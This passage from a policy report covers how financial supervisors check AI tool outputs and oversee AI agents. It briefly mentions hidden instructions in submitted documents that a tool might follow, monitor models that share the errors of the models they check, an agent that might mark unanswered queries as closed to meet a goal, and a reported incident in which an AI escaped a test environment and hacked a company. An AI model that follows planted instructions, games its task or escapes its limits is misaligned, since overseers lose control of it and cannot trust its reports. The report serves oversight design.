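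His argument is most useful when an authority is deciding whether to adopt a tool. If the team that wants it admits that the error rate is too high but says supervisors will catch the mistakes, the authority should ask for test results showing that they do.

### Which remedies help

Reasonable evidence supports showing sources. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on how people use AI answers and found that citations and visible inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. They think this is because citations make answers easier to check. But the skin specialists' results show that a citation made physicians much more likely to accept a wrong answer it seemed to support. Sources therefore help if the reviewer reads the cited passage and checks whether it proves the claim. The main drawback is the time this takes.

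The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

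These findings may be compatible. If explanations make people follow advice more often, they will raise average accuracy when the tool is usually right, but still do harm whenever it is wrong. An authority that mainly wants reviewers to catch errors should not count on explanations to help. Explanations also take supervisors time to read, though they take almost no effort to generate.

It is hard to tell whether people do better when they answer before seeing the AI's output. The skin specialists answered first and improved, but the study had no group that saw the tool's answer first, so the order may not have been the reason. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial that tried both orders. Doctors in both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The pathology experts answered first and still abandoned correct estimates.

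A variant that takes fewer resources is to interrupt reviewers with questions that force them to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this on people checking AI-assisted writing. Participants prompted about the AI's assumptions were less accurate than those given no prompt, while those given "what if" prompts did slightly better than those given none. Most differences in how often people missed errors were not statistically significant. An authority should therefore test such prompts before adding them to every form.

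Regardless of these results, answering first has the advantage of leaving a record of what the supervisor thought before the tool influenced her. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 corrections and 23 spoiled answers only because they had the physicians' first answers. Answering first saves hardly any time, so it makes most sense for a few important judgements.

Displaying confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a newer approach looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored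 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. Other models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which several models may share. If the models share a mistake, the light would be green on a wrong answer, giving the reviewer one more reason to accept it. An authority would have to pay for the additional models, check that it may send them confidential documents, and test how often the light is wrong.

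General warnings are the easiest remedy to provide and one of the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. Specific information works better. In another experiment they cite, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. An authority that has tested its tool by type of document already has this information and can show supervisors where to look, for example by warning them that the tool often misses rules in scanned annexes.

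Feedback on whether the advice was right made the largest difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Feedback takes no extra work in an experiment because the researchers already know the answers, but in supervision a second expert has to rework some cases. The reviewer also needs to hear the result while she still remembers why she accepted the tool's answer.

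## Reviewing one AI output, step by step

A supervisor who receives an AI output has to decide how much of it she can rely on. The procedure below is for material outputs that she checks in full.

1. Write down what she expects to find.
2. Mark the statements on which the tool's conclusion rests.
3. Open the source of each marked statement.
4. Search the original document for what the tool left out.
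5. Compare the main figures with independent ones.
6. Decide.
7. Record what she checked, what she changed and why.

### The recovery plan

The example is the recovery-plan tool that Prenio found in development at one authority. The authority runs the tool centrally, so a supervisor can't ask it follow-up questions and has to work from the tool's Excel file and the recovery plan.

The bank and its figures are invented, and the example assumes that EU rules apply. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1075* (2016) lists what a recovery plan must contain. For each option that could rescue the bank, the plan must give the expected impact, the assumptions behind any valuation, the obstacles and the time needed. It must also describe indicators, such as a liquidity ratio, that start the bank's crisis procedure when they reach a set level.

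The bank's plan is 300 pages long. In its worst scenario, customers withdraw deposits and the bank needs €1 billion in cash within 12 months. The plan would raise €1.2 billion: €600 million from selling a leasing subsidiary, €300 million from selling bonds and €300 million from lending less. The tool's 120-row spreadsheet lists every required element as present and classifies the plan as credible.

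### Writing down an expectation

Before she opens the spreadsheet, the supervisor spends 15 minutes writing down what a good plan for this bank would contain. She knows that a large share of its deposits comes from a few large companies, so she expects an indicator that would change if one of them left. She also expects the plan to name likely buyers for the leasing subsidiary, because last year's plan didn't.

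The spreadsheet lists the liquidity indicators as "present and adequate". The plan contains liquidity indicators, but none tracks the large depositors. Without her note, she would probably have agreed with that row.

A note such as "check capital and liquidity" is useless, because no output could contradict it. A note that uses the same phrases as the spreadsheet is also a bad sign, since she may have written it afterwards.

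### Marking the statements and opening their sources

To find the statements that matter, the supervisor asks which rows would change the conclusion if they were wrong. The European Banking Authority's *Comparative report on recovery options* (2017) explains that the law requires a plan to have enough plausible and viable options to make it reasonably likely that the bank could counter different scenarios "quickly and effectively". Rows about amounts, timing and obstacles therefore matter a lot, while the row naming the person who updates the plan matters little. She marks 40 of the 120 rows.

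This step can expose an unsupported conclusion. For example, the overall rating depends on the bank carrying out two of its options at the same time, but no row addresses whether it has the staff to do so.

Rows that the tool has not flagged for further review can also be decisive, so marking only the flagged rows is not enough. Another warning sign is that most of the marks are on names and dates, which are quick to check but rarely change a conclusion.

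Next, she opens the source of each marked row and reads the text around the cited passage. One row states that the bank can sell the subsidiary within nine months and cites page 143. That page does give nine months, but the period starts when a contract is signed. Four pages earlier, the bank allows five months to find a buyer. The whole sale would therefore take 14 months, and the bank needs the cash within 12.

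Perez-Cruz and colleagues' procedure for comparing bond prospectuses with capital rules sorts differences between two texts into five types, which also work as a checklist here. One text may narrow the other by adding a condition, expand it, omit part of it, contradict it, or leave the relationship unclear. A single added condition can matter a great deal. Swiss rules required the terms of certain Credit Suisse bonds to allow a full write-off before the bank received public support, at the latest. The prospectus added that this support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to. After the Swiss supervisor ordered about CHF 16.5 billion of these bonds to be written off in March 2023, bondholders challenged its view that the bank's emergency liquidity met the contract's terms.

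The supervisor should open the legal source as well as the plan, because the tool may have used an outdated version of the source. In another case, the Indian lender Yes Bank issued a bond in 2013 on terms that complied with the rules at the time but conflicted with those in force in 2020.

If a reviewer opens 40 sources in ten minutes, or comments "OK" on every row, she has probably confirmed only that the pages exist.

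### Searching for what the tool left out

The cited sources don't show what the tool left out, so the supervisor goes back to the plan with her own note and looks for the buyers and the depositor indicator. She also compares the table of contents with the pages cited in the spreadsheet, and reads the parts the tool never cited. A word search for "unless", "subject to" and "not yet" helps in a long document, though it doesn't work on scans without readable text.

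The tool did not cite Annex 7, a scanned shareholders' agreement that lets a minority owner of the leasing subsidiary block a sale. The European Commission's regulation requires banks to analyse such obstacles and propose solutions. The tool marked this element as present because the plan discusses three other obstacles.

Running the tool again may reveal more differences. Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran their procedure five times on each pair of documents and found 193 distinct possible differences. Of these, 45 appeared in all five runs and 56 in only one. A supervisor who sees a single run may miss differences that would appear in another, although some of the 56 may be false alarms. But if the tool can't read Annex 7, it will miss the minority owner every time. The researchers want authorities to measure how often a tool misses important differences before deciding how much of a document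 people must still read in full.

It is easy to tell when someone has skipped this step, because every page she opened is a page that the tool cited.

### Comparing with independent figures

The spreadsheet lists the leasing subsidiary's value as €600 million, the same figure as in the plan. The supervisor now has to check whether the plan is right. The bank's regular returns show that the subsidiary has net assets of €400 million and that its profit has fallen for two years. In three recent sales, similar companies sold for about three quarters of their net assets. That suggests a price of roughly €300 million, which would reduce the total from €1.2 billion to €900 million, less than the bank needs.

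Three sales are weak evidence, and the bank may have good reasons for a higher price, which the supervisor can ask for. The comparison reveals an error that checking the tool's output against the plan would miss, because the tool reported the plan accurately.

The comparison is worthless if both figures come from the same source. A slide from the bank's investor presentation may repeat the €600 million, but this doesn't confirm the figure, because the bank supplied it both times. The returns also come from the bank, so they are only partly independent, though they follow fixed definitions and the authority can compare them over time.

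### Deciding and recording

The European Commission's regulation has one article on the completeness of recovery plans and another on their quality. The tool found every required element, and the supervisor could easily mistake this for evidence that the plan is credible. She accepts that the required elements are present but rejects the rating. She asks the bank for a realistic price and timetable, the minority owner's position, and an indicator for large depositors.

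The reviewer should be able to give reasons for her decision without mentioning the tool. If her decision repeats the tool's wording, or her rating falls, for no stated reason, halfway between her first expectation and the tool's rating, she may have deferred to the tool without noticing.

The record can be short. She fills it in as she works, because at the end of the week she will no longer remember which pages she opened. Four of its rows might look like this:

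| Statement in the tool's output | What she opened | What she found | Change and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale takes nine months | Plan, pages 139 and 143 | Nine months from signing, plus five to find a buyer | Changed to 14 months, which is too late for the worst scenario |
| The plan covers obstacles to the sale | Annex 7, not cited by the tool | A minority owner can block the sale | Added, because the plan offers no solution |
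| The sale raises €600 million | Plan, page 150; returns; three recent sales | About €300 million seems more likely | Total lowered to €900 million, below the €1 billion needed |
| Bond sales raise €300 million | Plan, page 161; returns | The figures match | None |

The record should also include the versions of the tool and the plan, the time spent, and anything she did not check. Machado expects compliance rules to provide "traceability from data to decision", and this record would let a colleague retrace the decision a year later.

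Filling in the record can expose mistakes. The supervisor may notice that she has changed the timetable in one row but left a sentence in the summary that still says the cash will come within a year. A record that reads "reviewed, no issues" or lists changes without reasons can't expose mistakes in this way.

### How long the review takes

Suppose an experienced supervisor needs six hours to assess such a plan by hand, including comparing figures and writing up the assessment. With the tool, she spends one hour obtaining and reading the output. Opening the sources of 40 statements at four minutes each takes another 2 hours 40 minutes, so the total is 3 hours 40 minutes.

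That total covers only the statements the tool made. The expectation, the search for omissions, the independent figures and the record might add 90 minutes.

| What the supervisor does | Time | Saved compared with six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the output and approves it | 1 h | 5 h (83%) |
| Also checks 10 of the 40 statements | 1 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min (72%) |
| Checks all 40 statements | 3 h 40 min | 2 h 20 min (39%) |
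| Checks all 40 and completes the other steps | 5 h 10 min | 50 min (14%) |

A manager who sees only the hours will think the supervisor in the first row is the most efficient. All four can say they reviewed the plan, and if the tool made no serious mistake this time, all four reach the same conclusion. If two of the 40 statements are wrong, someone who checks ten at random has a 56% chance of missing both.

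An authority that promised its board an 83% saving has in effect assumed that nobody will check anything. A more realistic estimate, which includes a full review, is 14%. If opening a source takes an average of more than about five minutes, rather than the four assumed here, the full review takes longer than doing the work by hand. Small conveniences, such as links that open the plan at the cited paragraph, are therefore worth paying for.

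Besides saving hours, the tool may find things that a tired supervisor would miss late in a long document. If the authority's tests show that certain rows are almost never wrong, it can save more time by checking only a random sample of them.

### When the bank writes with AI and the authority reads with AI

Recovery plans show how the "AI talking to AI" that worries Machado could hide real risks, but he gives no figures on how often this happens.

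The list of required elements is public, so a bank can give it to a language model along with last year's plan and ask for a new plan that covers every element. The model will write a section on obstacles even if nobody at the bank has thought about them, and the authority's tool will find that section. In the past, a missing section was a useful sign that the bank hadn't done the work. Once a complete text takes almost no effort to produce, its completeness is very weak evidence that it has. A submitted document can also influence the tool directly, for instance if it contains a hidden instruction that the tool follows.

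The ECB's three countermeasures all require the supervisor to look beyond the text. The first is to sample raw data. She could ask for the leasing subsidiary's contract file, draw 30 contracts at random, and check whether the customers are paying and what the leased machines are worth. If many customers are behind on payments, a buyer will notice too.

The second is to check the bank's narrative against independent indicators, as in the comparison of sale prices. She should choose indicators that the plan's author could not adjust, such as market prices or figures the bank reported before it started drafting.

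The third is to question anything that looks too neat. In a real plan, some options are slow and others were considered and dropped. If each option takes exactly six months and every obstacle has a solution, the supervisor should ask who worked out the details. Neatness is a reason to ask questions but not to lower the rating. It doesn't prove that the bank used AI or that the plan is wrong, and using AI for drafting isn't an offence.

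The quickest test is often to call the bank's treasurer and ask what she would do on the first day. The supervisor can also ask whether the bank has rehearsed the plan. The EBA (2026) found that these dry runs are highly effective in making plans usable, although EU rules don't explicitly cover them. They are less effective if a bank holds them mainly to satisfy its supervisors, so the supervisor can ask which senior managers took part and what the bank changed afterwards.

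### Invented references in an Australian government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automates penalties for job seekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a book and a journal article that do not exist. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors. Correspondence released by DEWR (2025) shows that the department learned of them from a journalist.

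In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its team had used generative AI near the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Team members had received training on the importance of checking output against sources. They had reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

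Looking up the sources would have caught these errors, because the book does not exist and the court order has no paragraph 25. DEWR's staff looked at the draft's footnotes three days before the date of the final report and listed several broken links under "formatting issues". Testing the links could not have exposed the invented book, because its footnotes in the final report had no link.

The case also shows a gap in the seven steps. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. If that is true, a reviewer who marked only the statements that the conclusion rests on might never have looked for the book. Someone should therefore confirm that every reference and quotation in a document exists, however unimportant it seems, before the document leaves the authority. DEWR's later check of the final report covered 141 footnotes, which would take less than five hours at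 two minutes each.

In that check, staff marked each footnote "Accurate" or "Review required" and usually added a note or a link. This is a good format for a record, but it had no column for whether the source supported the sentence. The journalist had raised that problem too. Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong title, and the article's argument allegedly didn't fit the recommendation it was cited to support. Deloitte disputed this.

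Deloitte might have avoided a second embarrassment if it had kept a record of which sources its team had opened. On 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. In letters from September released by DEWR (2025), the department asked for A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte conceded that the summary of the court case in the main text also contained errors. The report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows that the department had to publish another corrected version in February 2026.

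Some of the corrections also raise doubts. Deloitte had cited the invented book six times, mostly with different page numbers, and replaced all six citations with the same chapter from a real book, without page numbers. The chapter exists, but it may not support all six statements. When a reviewer receives a replacement source, she has to check the original sentence against it.

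## Oversight when there is too much to check by hand

Suppose an authority has a tool that checks the figures firms file and raises an alert when one looks wrong. The tool raises 1,000 alerts a day. Four reviewers each have six hours a day for these alerts, and a proper check takes 12 minutes, so together they can check 120 a day.

Checking every alert would take 200 hours of work a day, enough for 34 reviewers. If the authority told its four reviewers to clear the whole list each day, they would have less than a minute and a half per alert. If they kept checking properly and left the rest for later, 4,400 alerts would be waiting after the first week, more than seven weeks' work for the team.

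Grouping alerts with the same cause helps a little. If a bank reports in thousands instead of millions, that one mistake may trigger 200 alerts. A reviewer can deal with them together if she checks that no other problem is hidden among them. The authority still has to decide which of the remaining alerts will go unread.

### Deciding what people read

If the tool gives each alert a score, the authority can raise the threshold for review until only 120 alerts a day remain. People still control the threshold and decide every case above it. Everything below it goes unread, and the same kinds of problem may be missed every day. For example, if the tool gives low scores to problems at small insurers, reviewers may never see one.

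A threshold chosen this way also reflects the size of the team rather than the level of risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 alerts point to a serious problem, and 35 of those are among the top 120. The authority then leaves 15 alerts about serious problems unread each day, and it needs to know this when it decides how many reviewers to employ.

It can find out by sampling according to risk, so that reviewers read many of the alerts that matter most and a few of the others. The four reviewers might divide their day like this:

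| Alerts about | Alerts a day | Share reviewed | Reviewed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and liquidity at large banks | 60 | All | 60 |
| Other figures at large banks, and capital and liquidity at smaller firms | 240 | 1 in 6 | 40 |
| Everything else | 700 | 1 in 35 | 20 |

Over 20 working days, they would read 400 of the 14,000 alerts in the last row. If four of the 400 are serious, the best estimate is that 140 of the 14,000 are, 136 of them unread. With so few serious cases in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about 40 to 360. The authority might decide to hire another reviewer or improve the tool even if the total were only 40.

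People decide how to group the alerts, what share of each group to read, and what to do about each alert they read. Errors in the unread alerts still get through, but the authority has a rough estimate of how many there are. The estimate is reliable only if reviewers choose alerts at random within each group instead of picking those that look interesting. The authority should also group alerts by facts that the tool did not produce, such as the size of the firm.

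In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on firms' use of AI, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The guidance gives a low confidence score as one example of when people might intervene. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that the FSB had left out the most important criterion, whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. This is a fair criticism of confidence scores, because the tool itself produces them.

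### Automatic checks and shared errors

Software can check all 1,000 alerts. Suppose a language model writes a short explanation of each one, for example that a bank's deposits fell because it sold a branch network. A simple program can test whether each quoted passage appears in the bank's documents, whether the figures match the return, and whether the totals add up. People control the rules for these tests and decide what to do when an explanation fails a test. Errors that no rule covers will pass. For example, the sale of the branches may be real and correctly quoted but explain only a tenth of the fall in deposits.

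A second language model can look for errors of this kind. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some markets regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge". People still choose the second model, write its instructions and examine the outputs it rejects, but they don't see wrong outputs that both models accept.

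The number of errors that the second model misses depends on whether the two models fail for the same reasons. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 explanations are wrong and the second model normally catches 90% of errors. If the two models fail independently, 10 errors remain. If instead 40 of the 100 errors have a cause that affects both models, and the second model catches none of those 40 but 54 of the other 60, then 46 errors remain.

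Two models can share an error for several reasons:

- Developers may have trained both on much of the same text, including the same outdated description of a rule.
- Both may receive the same passages from the same search. If the search missed an annex, the second model will find that the explanation agrees with everything it was given.
- Both may follow the same ambiguous instruction, such as a grading scale that doesn't define "material".
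- The second model may read the first one's reasoning and accept it because it sounds convincing.

Buying the two tools from different vendors may not help, because both vendors may have built on the same model. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that 69% of all respondents to the Cambridge survey, which also covered financial firms and AI vendors, relied on OpenAI. The FSB warns that common models and datasets can lead to correlated behaviour across firms, which might all sell the same assets in a crisis. Two tools built on the same model could similarly make the same mistakes.

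The authority can make shared errors less likely by using a second model from another developer, giving it the original documents, and hiding the first model's reasoning. It should then test the two models together on cases with known errors and count the errors that both miss. The second model's catch rate alone would overstate how well the two work together.

The second model is useful even with the shared errors. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct explanations, reviewers receive 45 false alarms along with the 54 real errors. Four people can check these 99 outputs in a day. That leaves them at most 21 checks for a random sample of the outputs both models accepted. Without that sample, they would not learn about the other 46 errors.

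### When an agent acts before anyone looks

The authority could also let an AI agent handle the alerts. The agent might open the bank's return, compare it with earlier ones, search the correspondence, write to the bank for an explanation, and record the answer.

Even a single task can be too much to check when an agent does it. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If a task has 200 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The agent may correct some of these errors, and others won't matter. A reviewer who spent a minute on each step would need more than three hours per task, so the team could check only seven tasks a day.

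Checking only the final result can miss an early mistake. For example, if the agent opens the parent company's return instead of the subsidiary's, every later comparison uses the wrong figures, but the final letter still reads well. The FSB therefore suggests documenting the key intermediate steps, including which data and tools the agent used. A reviewer can then start with the few steps that the rest depend on, such as the choice of return.

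#### Limiting what the agent can reach

An authority can prevent some errors by restricting the agent's access. The FSB recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. The agent in the example needs only to read one bank's returns and correspondence and save text in a drafts folder, so it would have no permission to read other banks' files, change the official figures or send email.

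These limits let people control what the agent can access, even when they don't know what it is doing. If it misinterprets its instructions, or a bank's document contains a hidden command, it still can't send one bank's confidential data to another. But it can still make any mistake its permissions allow. A read-only agent can miss a falling liquidity ratio, and a supervisor who trusts its summary will miss it too.

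Permissions also need regular review. The FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), says that agents' capabilities can change, especially if they "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". For example, an agent that was harmless when it had access only to a drafts folder poses a different risk once someone connects it to the authority's email system.

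#### Approving the steps that can't be undone

The agent can do most of its work alone and stop for a person's approval before a step that the authority can't easily undo, such as writing to a bank, deleting a record or publishing a warning. The approver can still miss mistakes in the earlier steps, because they may see only the proposed step and the agent's reasons for it.

The number of approvals has to fit the time reviewers have. If the agent proposes 100 letters a day and each needs a 12-minute check, the reviewers spend 20 of their combined 24 hours on them. At 300 letters, approval would become a formality. The authority would have to let the agent propose fewer letters, or have people approve something other than individual letters.

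The FSB draft describes a large bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each rule before it goes live. The Asian Banker reports that the agent helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and that fraud losses fell by over 20% from the same period a year earlier. Other changes may have contributed to that fall, and the figures don't show how many bad rules the analysts stopped.

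An authority could similarly approve a rule that sends a standard query whenever a bank's liquidity ratio falls by a certain amount within a month. Before approving it, a supervisor could run it on last year's returns to see which banks would have received a query and which troubled banks it would have missed. She controls the rule, but cases it handles badly will go through unchecked. This may be acceptable for a standard query, but a finding against a bank needs individual review.

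#### Stopping the agent

The authority also needs a way to stop the agent. The FSB's options range from a complete shutdown to gradually handing the work back to people. Stopping the agent limits further damage but doesn't reverse what it has already done. If an agent sends a mistaken query to a different bank every minute and someone notices after 45 minutes, 45 banks have received one. An automatic limit of ten queries an hour would have kept the number to ten.

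The stop should cut off the agent's access to other systems, because an instruction to stop may fail if the agent misreads it. Someone on duty must have the power to use the stop without asking permission, and the log must show which tasks are half finished. The authority should test both the stop and the access limits. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's technology escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A financial authority's agent would normally have a much narrower task, but the incident is a good reason not to assume that a limit works just because someone has configured it.

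### How far authorities use agents

In the Cambridge survey, about 28% of authorities were using agents, which is about 36 authorities if all 130 answered the question. That figure includes authorities that are only piloting agents, along with those that are scaling them up or describe them as transforming their work. A pilot may involve just two analysts trying out a product for a month.

In their S&P Global report, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues found only a handful of supervisors prototyping and testing low-risk applications. They cite the Cambridge figure and call it "somewhat higher". Their evidence includes confidential interviews at six authorities and a survey of 148 supervisors. Most of the agents they found are assistants that summarise meetings, help with coding or guide inspectors, and few run a process by themselves. Some of the difference from the Cambridge figure probably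 arises because one respondent may count such an assistant as an agent while another calls it a chatbot.

The two accounts are compatible if many authorities are trying out assistants but very few let an agent act alone. Fernández and colleagues wrote the report with a company that owns a platform for government technology. That gives the company an interest in wider adoption, so the report's low estimate is more credible than a high one would have been.

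One central bank interviewed for the report has an agent that identifies high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggests next steps to analysts. The agent reportedly cut review time from a week to less than a day and flagged issues that people might have missed. The report gives no error rate, so the time saved may come partly from dropping checks that people used to do. Other authorities are building several agents, each for one data source, which supervisors query through a central chatbot. Some plan to use agents to analyse complaints and review the quality of banks' assets.

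### Keeping pace with firms

Regulators must adopt AI agents to match the systems they oversee, according to Global News's account of the Cambridge report. Financial firms are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. If a bank's agents can move money or change prices within seconds, a supervisor who reads a monthly return will learn about a problem too late.

This is a strong argument for faster monitoring but a weaker one for letting agents act, because much of supervision doesn't run at machine speed. A bank must normally have time to comment before the ECB makes a decision, however quickly an agent drafts it. Authorities could also close some of the gap without agents, simply by sending firms a questionnaire. Only 24% of the authorities surveyed collect data on firms' use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years.

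Fernández and colleagues point out that agents are both valuable and risky because they use sensitive data and are built into specialised work. They want authorities to have robust controls before agents go beyond pilots. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in finance in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and tightly limited tools. The paper is largely conceptual, but the approach it predicts would be a sensible way for authorities to start. An agent that watches markets all night and can only send alerts would give supervisors most of the speed they need, although they would have more alerts to check.

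### Guidance for firms that authorities can borrow

The FSB wrote its June draft guidance for financial firms, and it isn't binding even on them. The FSB calls real-time human monitoring of AI agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows, and says that detecting errors may in some cases require another AI system. It also lists as a misconception the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. For highly autonomous systems, it describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much freedom the system has and manages its overall impact. Firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

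The final version, published on 15 October 2026, is stricter about agents. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

Authorities can adopt the idea of triggers, but they need different ones. The draft suggests human approval for transactions above a certain value, whereas an authority's agent would rarely move money. An authority could instead require approval for any message to a firm, any change to a firm's score, and any use of data outside the task. It also has less reason than a firm to accept errors in exchange for speed. A bank can compensate a customer whose payment its agent blocked, but an authority can't easily repair the damage if its agent closes an alert about a bank that later fails.

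The draft also recommends that staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped to build it. This advice also suits financial supervisors, though a small authority with a single data team may have to ask its internal auditors or another authority for help.

The FSB's draft suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this recommendation from the final version, which instead emphasises that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, a new employee told to close all open queries by Friday would probably ask what to do about banks that hadn't replied, whereas an agent might mark those queries as closed. The authority should therefore specify what counts as a closed query, and test the agent on a copy of the database before giving it access to the real one.

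## The skills supervisors need and how to keep them

Every way of overseeing an AI tool relies on people who can recognise a wrong answer. An authority can buy a better tool within months, but supervisors need years to learn how banks get into trouble. They may lose part of that skill if they leave most of the work to the tool.

### Five abilities a reviewer needs

An authority can't check whether someone has "AI literacy" unless it says what a literate reviewer can do. A supervisor who reviews material outputs needs five abilities, and a colleague can test each of them:

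- She can judge the case unaided. Given a bank's recovery plan and returns but no tool, she reaches a rating that experienced colleagues would accept, and she can say what evidence would change it.
- She knows where this particular tool tends to fail. She can name the documents, languages and questions that caused the most errors in the authority's tests.
- She can trace a claim to its source. She decides whether the cited passage supports the claim, and notices if the passage only repeats what the bank says about itself.
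- She can read an error rate. If a tool made six errors in 200 test cases, she asks which cases and which errors, and she knows that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.
- She can defend an override to a manager, using evidence about the bank.

The last of these takes practice. A manager may well ask a supervisor why she disagrees with a tool that was right about the last 50 banks. A good answer gives a specific reason, such as that a minority owner can block the sale under an agreement the tool couldn't read. It isn't enough to say that the result looks wrong in her experience.

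### What to leave to specialists

An authority needs a few people who can draw a sample of test cases, organise the reference answers and calculate how far to trust the result. It also needs data specialists who make sure the tool receives complete, current and readable documents. Someone has to negotiate contracts that require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, let the authority test the new version, and protect confidential data. Supervisors themselves don't need to know how to build a language model or design a test of one.

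Reviewers and data specialists depend on each other. A reviewer who notices that the tool has skipped three annexes in a week should report it, and a data specialist can then find out whether the scanner, the search or the model caused the problem. The specialist can measure how often this happens, but usually can't say whether a missing annex changes the assessment of a bank.

For the same reason, training in AI can't replace knowledge of supervision. A course can teach reviewers that AI tools leave things out, but to notice that a plan for selling a subsidiary doesn't mention its other owners, a reviewer has to know that other owners can block a sale.

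Research in medicine offers some support for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and diagnosis, including the trial in Pakistan in which flawed advice misled physicians who had just completed AI training. It also cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

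But professional knowledge isn't enough to make good use of a strong AI tool either. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Machado describes deskilling as people routinely accepting AI output and eventually losing their ability to challenge it. Automation bias can appear on a reviewer's first day with a tool, but a lasting loss of ability takes longer to develop, and there is much less evidence for it.

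The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was active on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

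Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. The doctors were also busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795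 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, and the records don't show how long each inspection took.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a further objection that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weaker than it sounds for one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, but it was harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but there were few of them.

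A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last rate was not significantly different from their first. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the trial found no clear sign that they learned from it.

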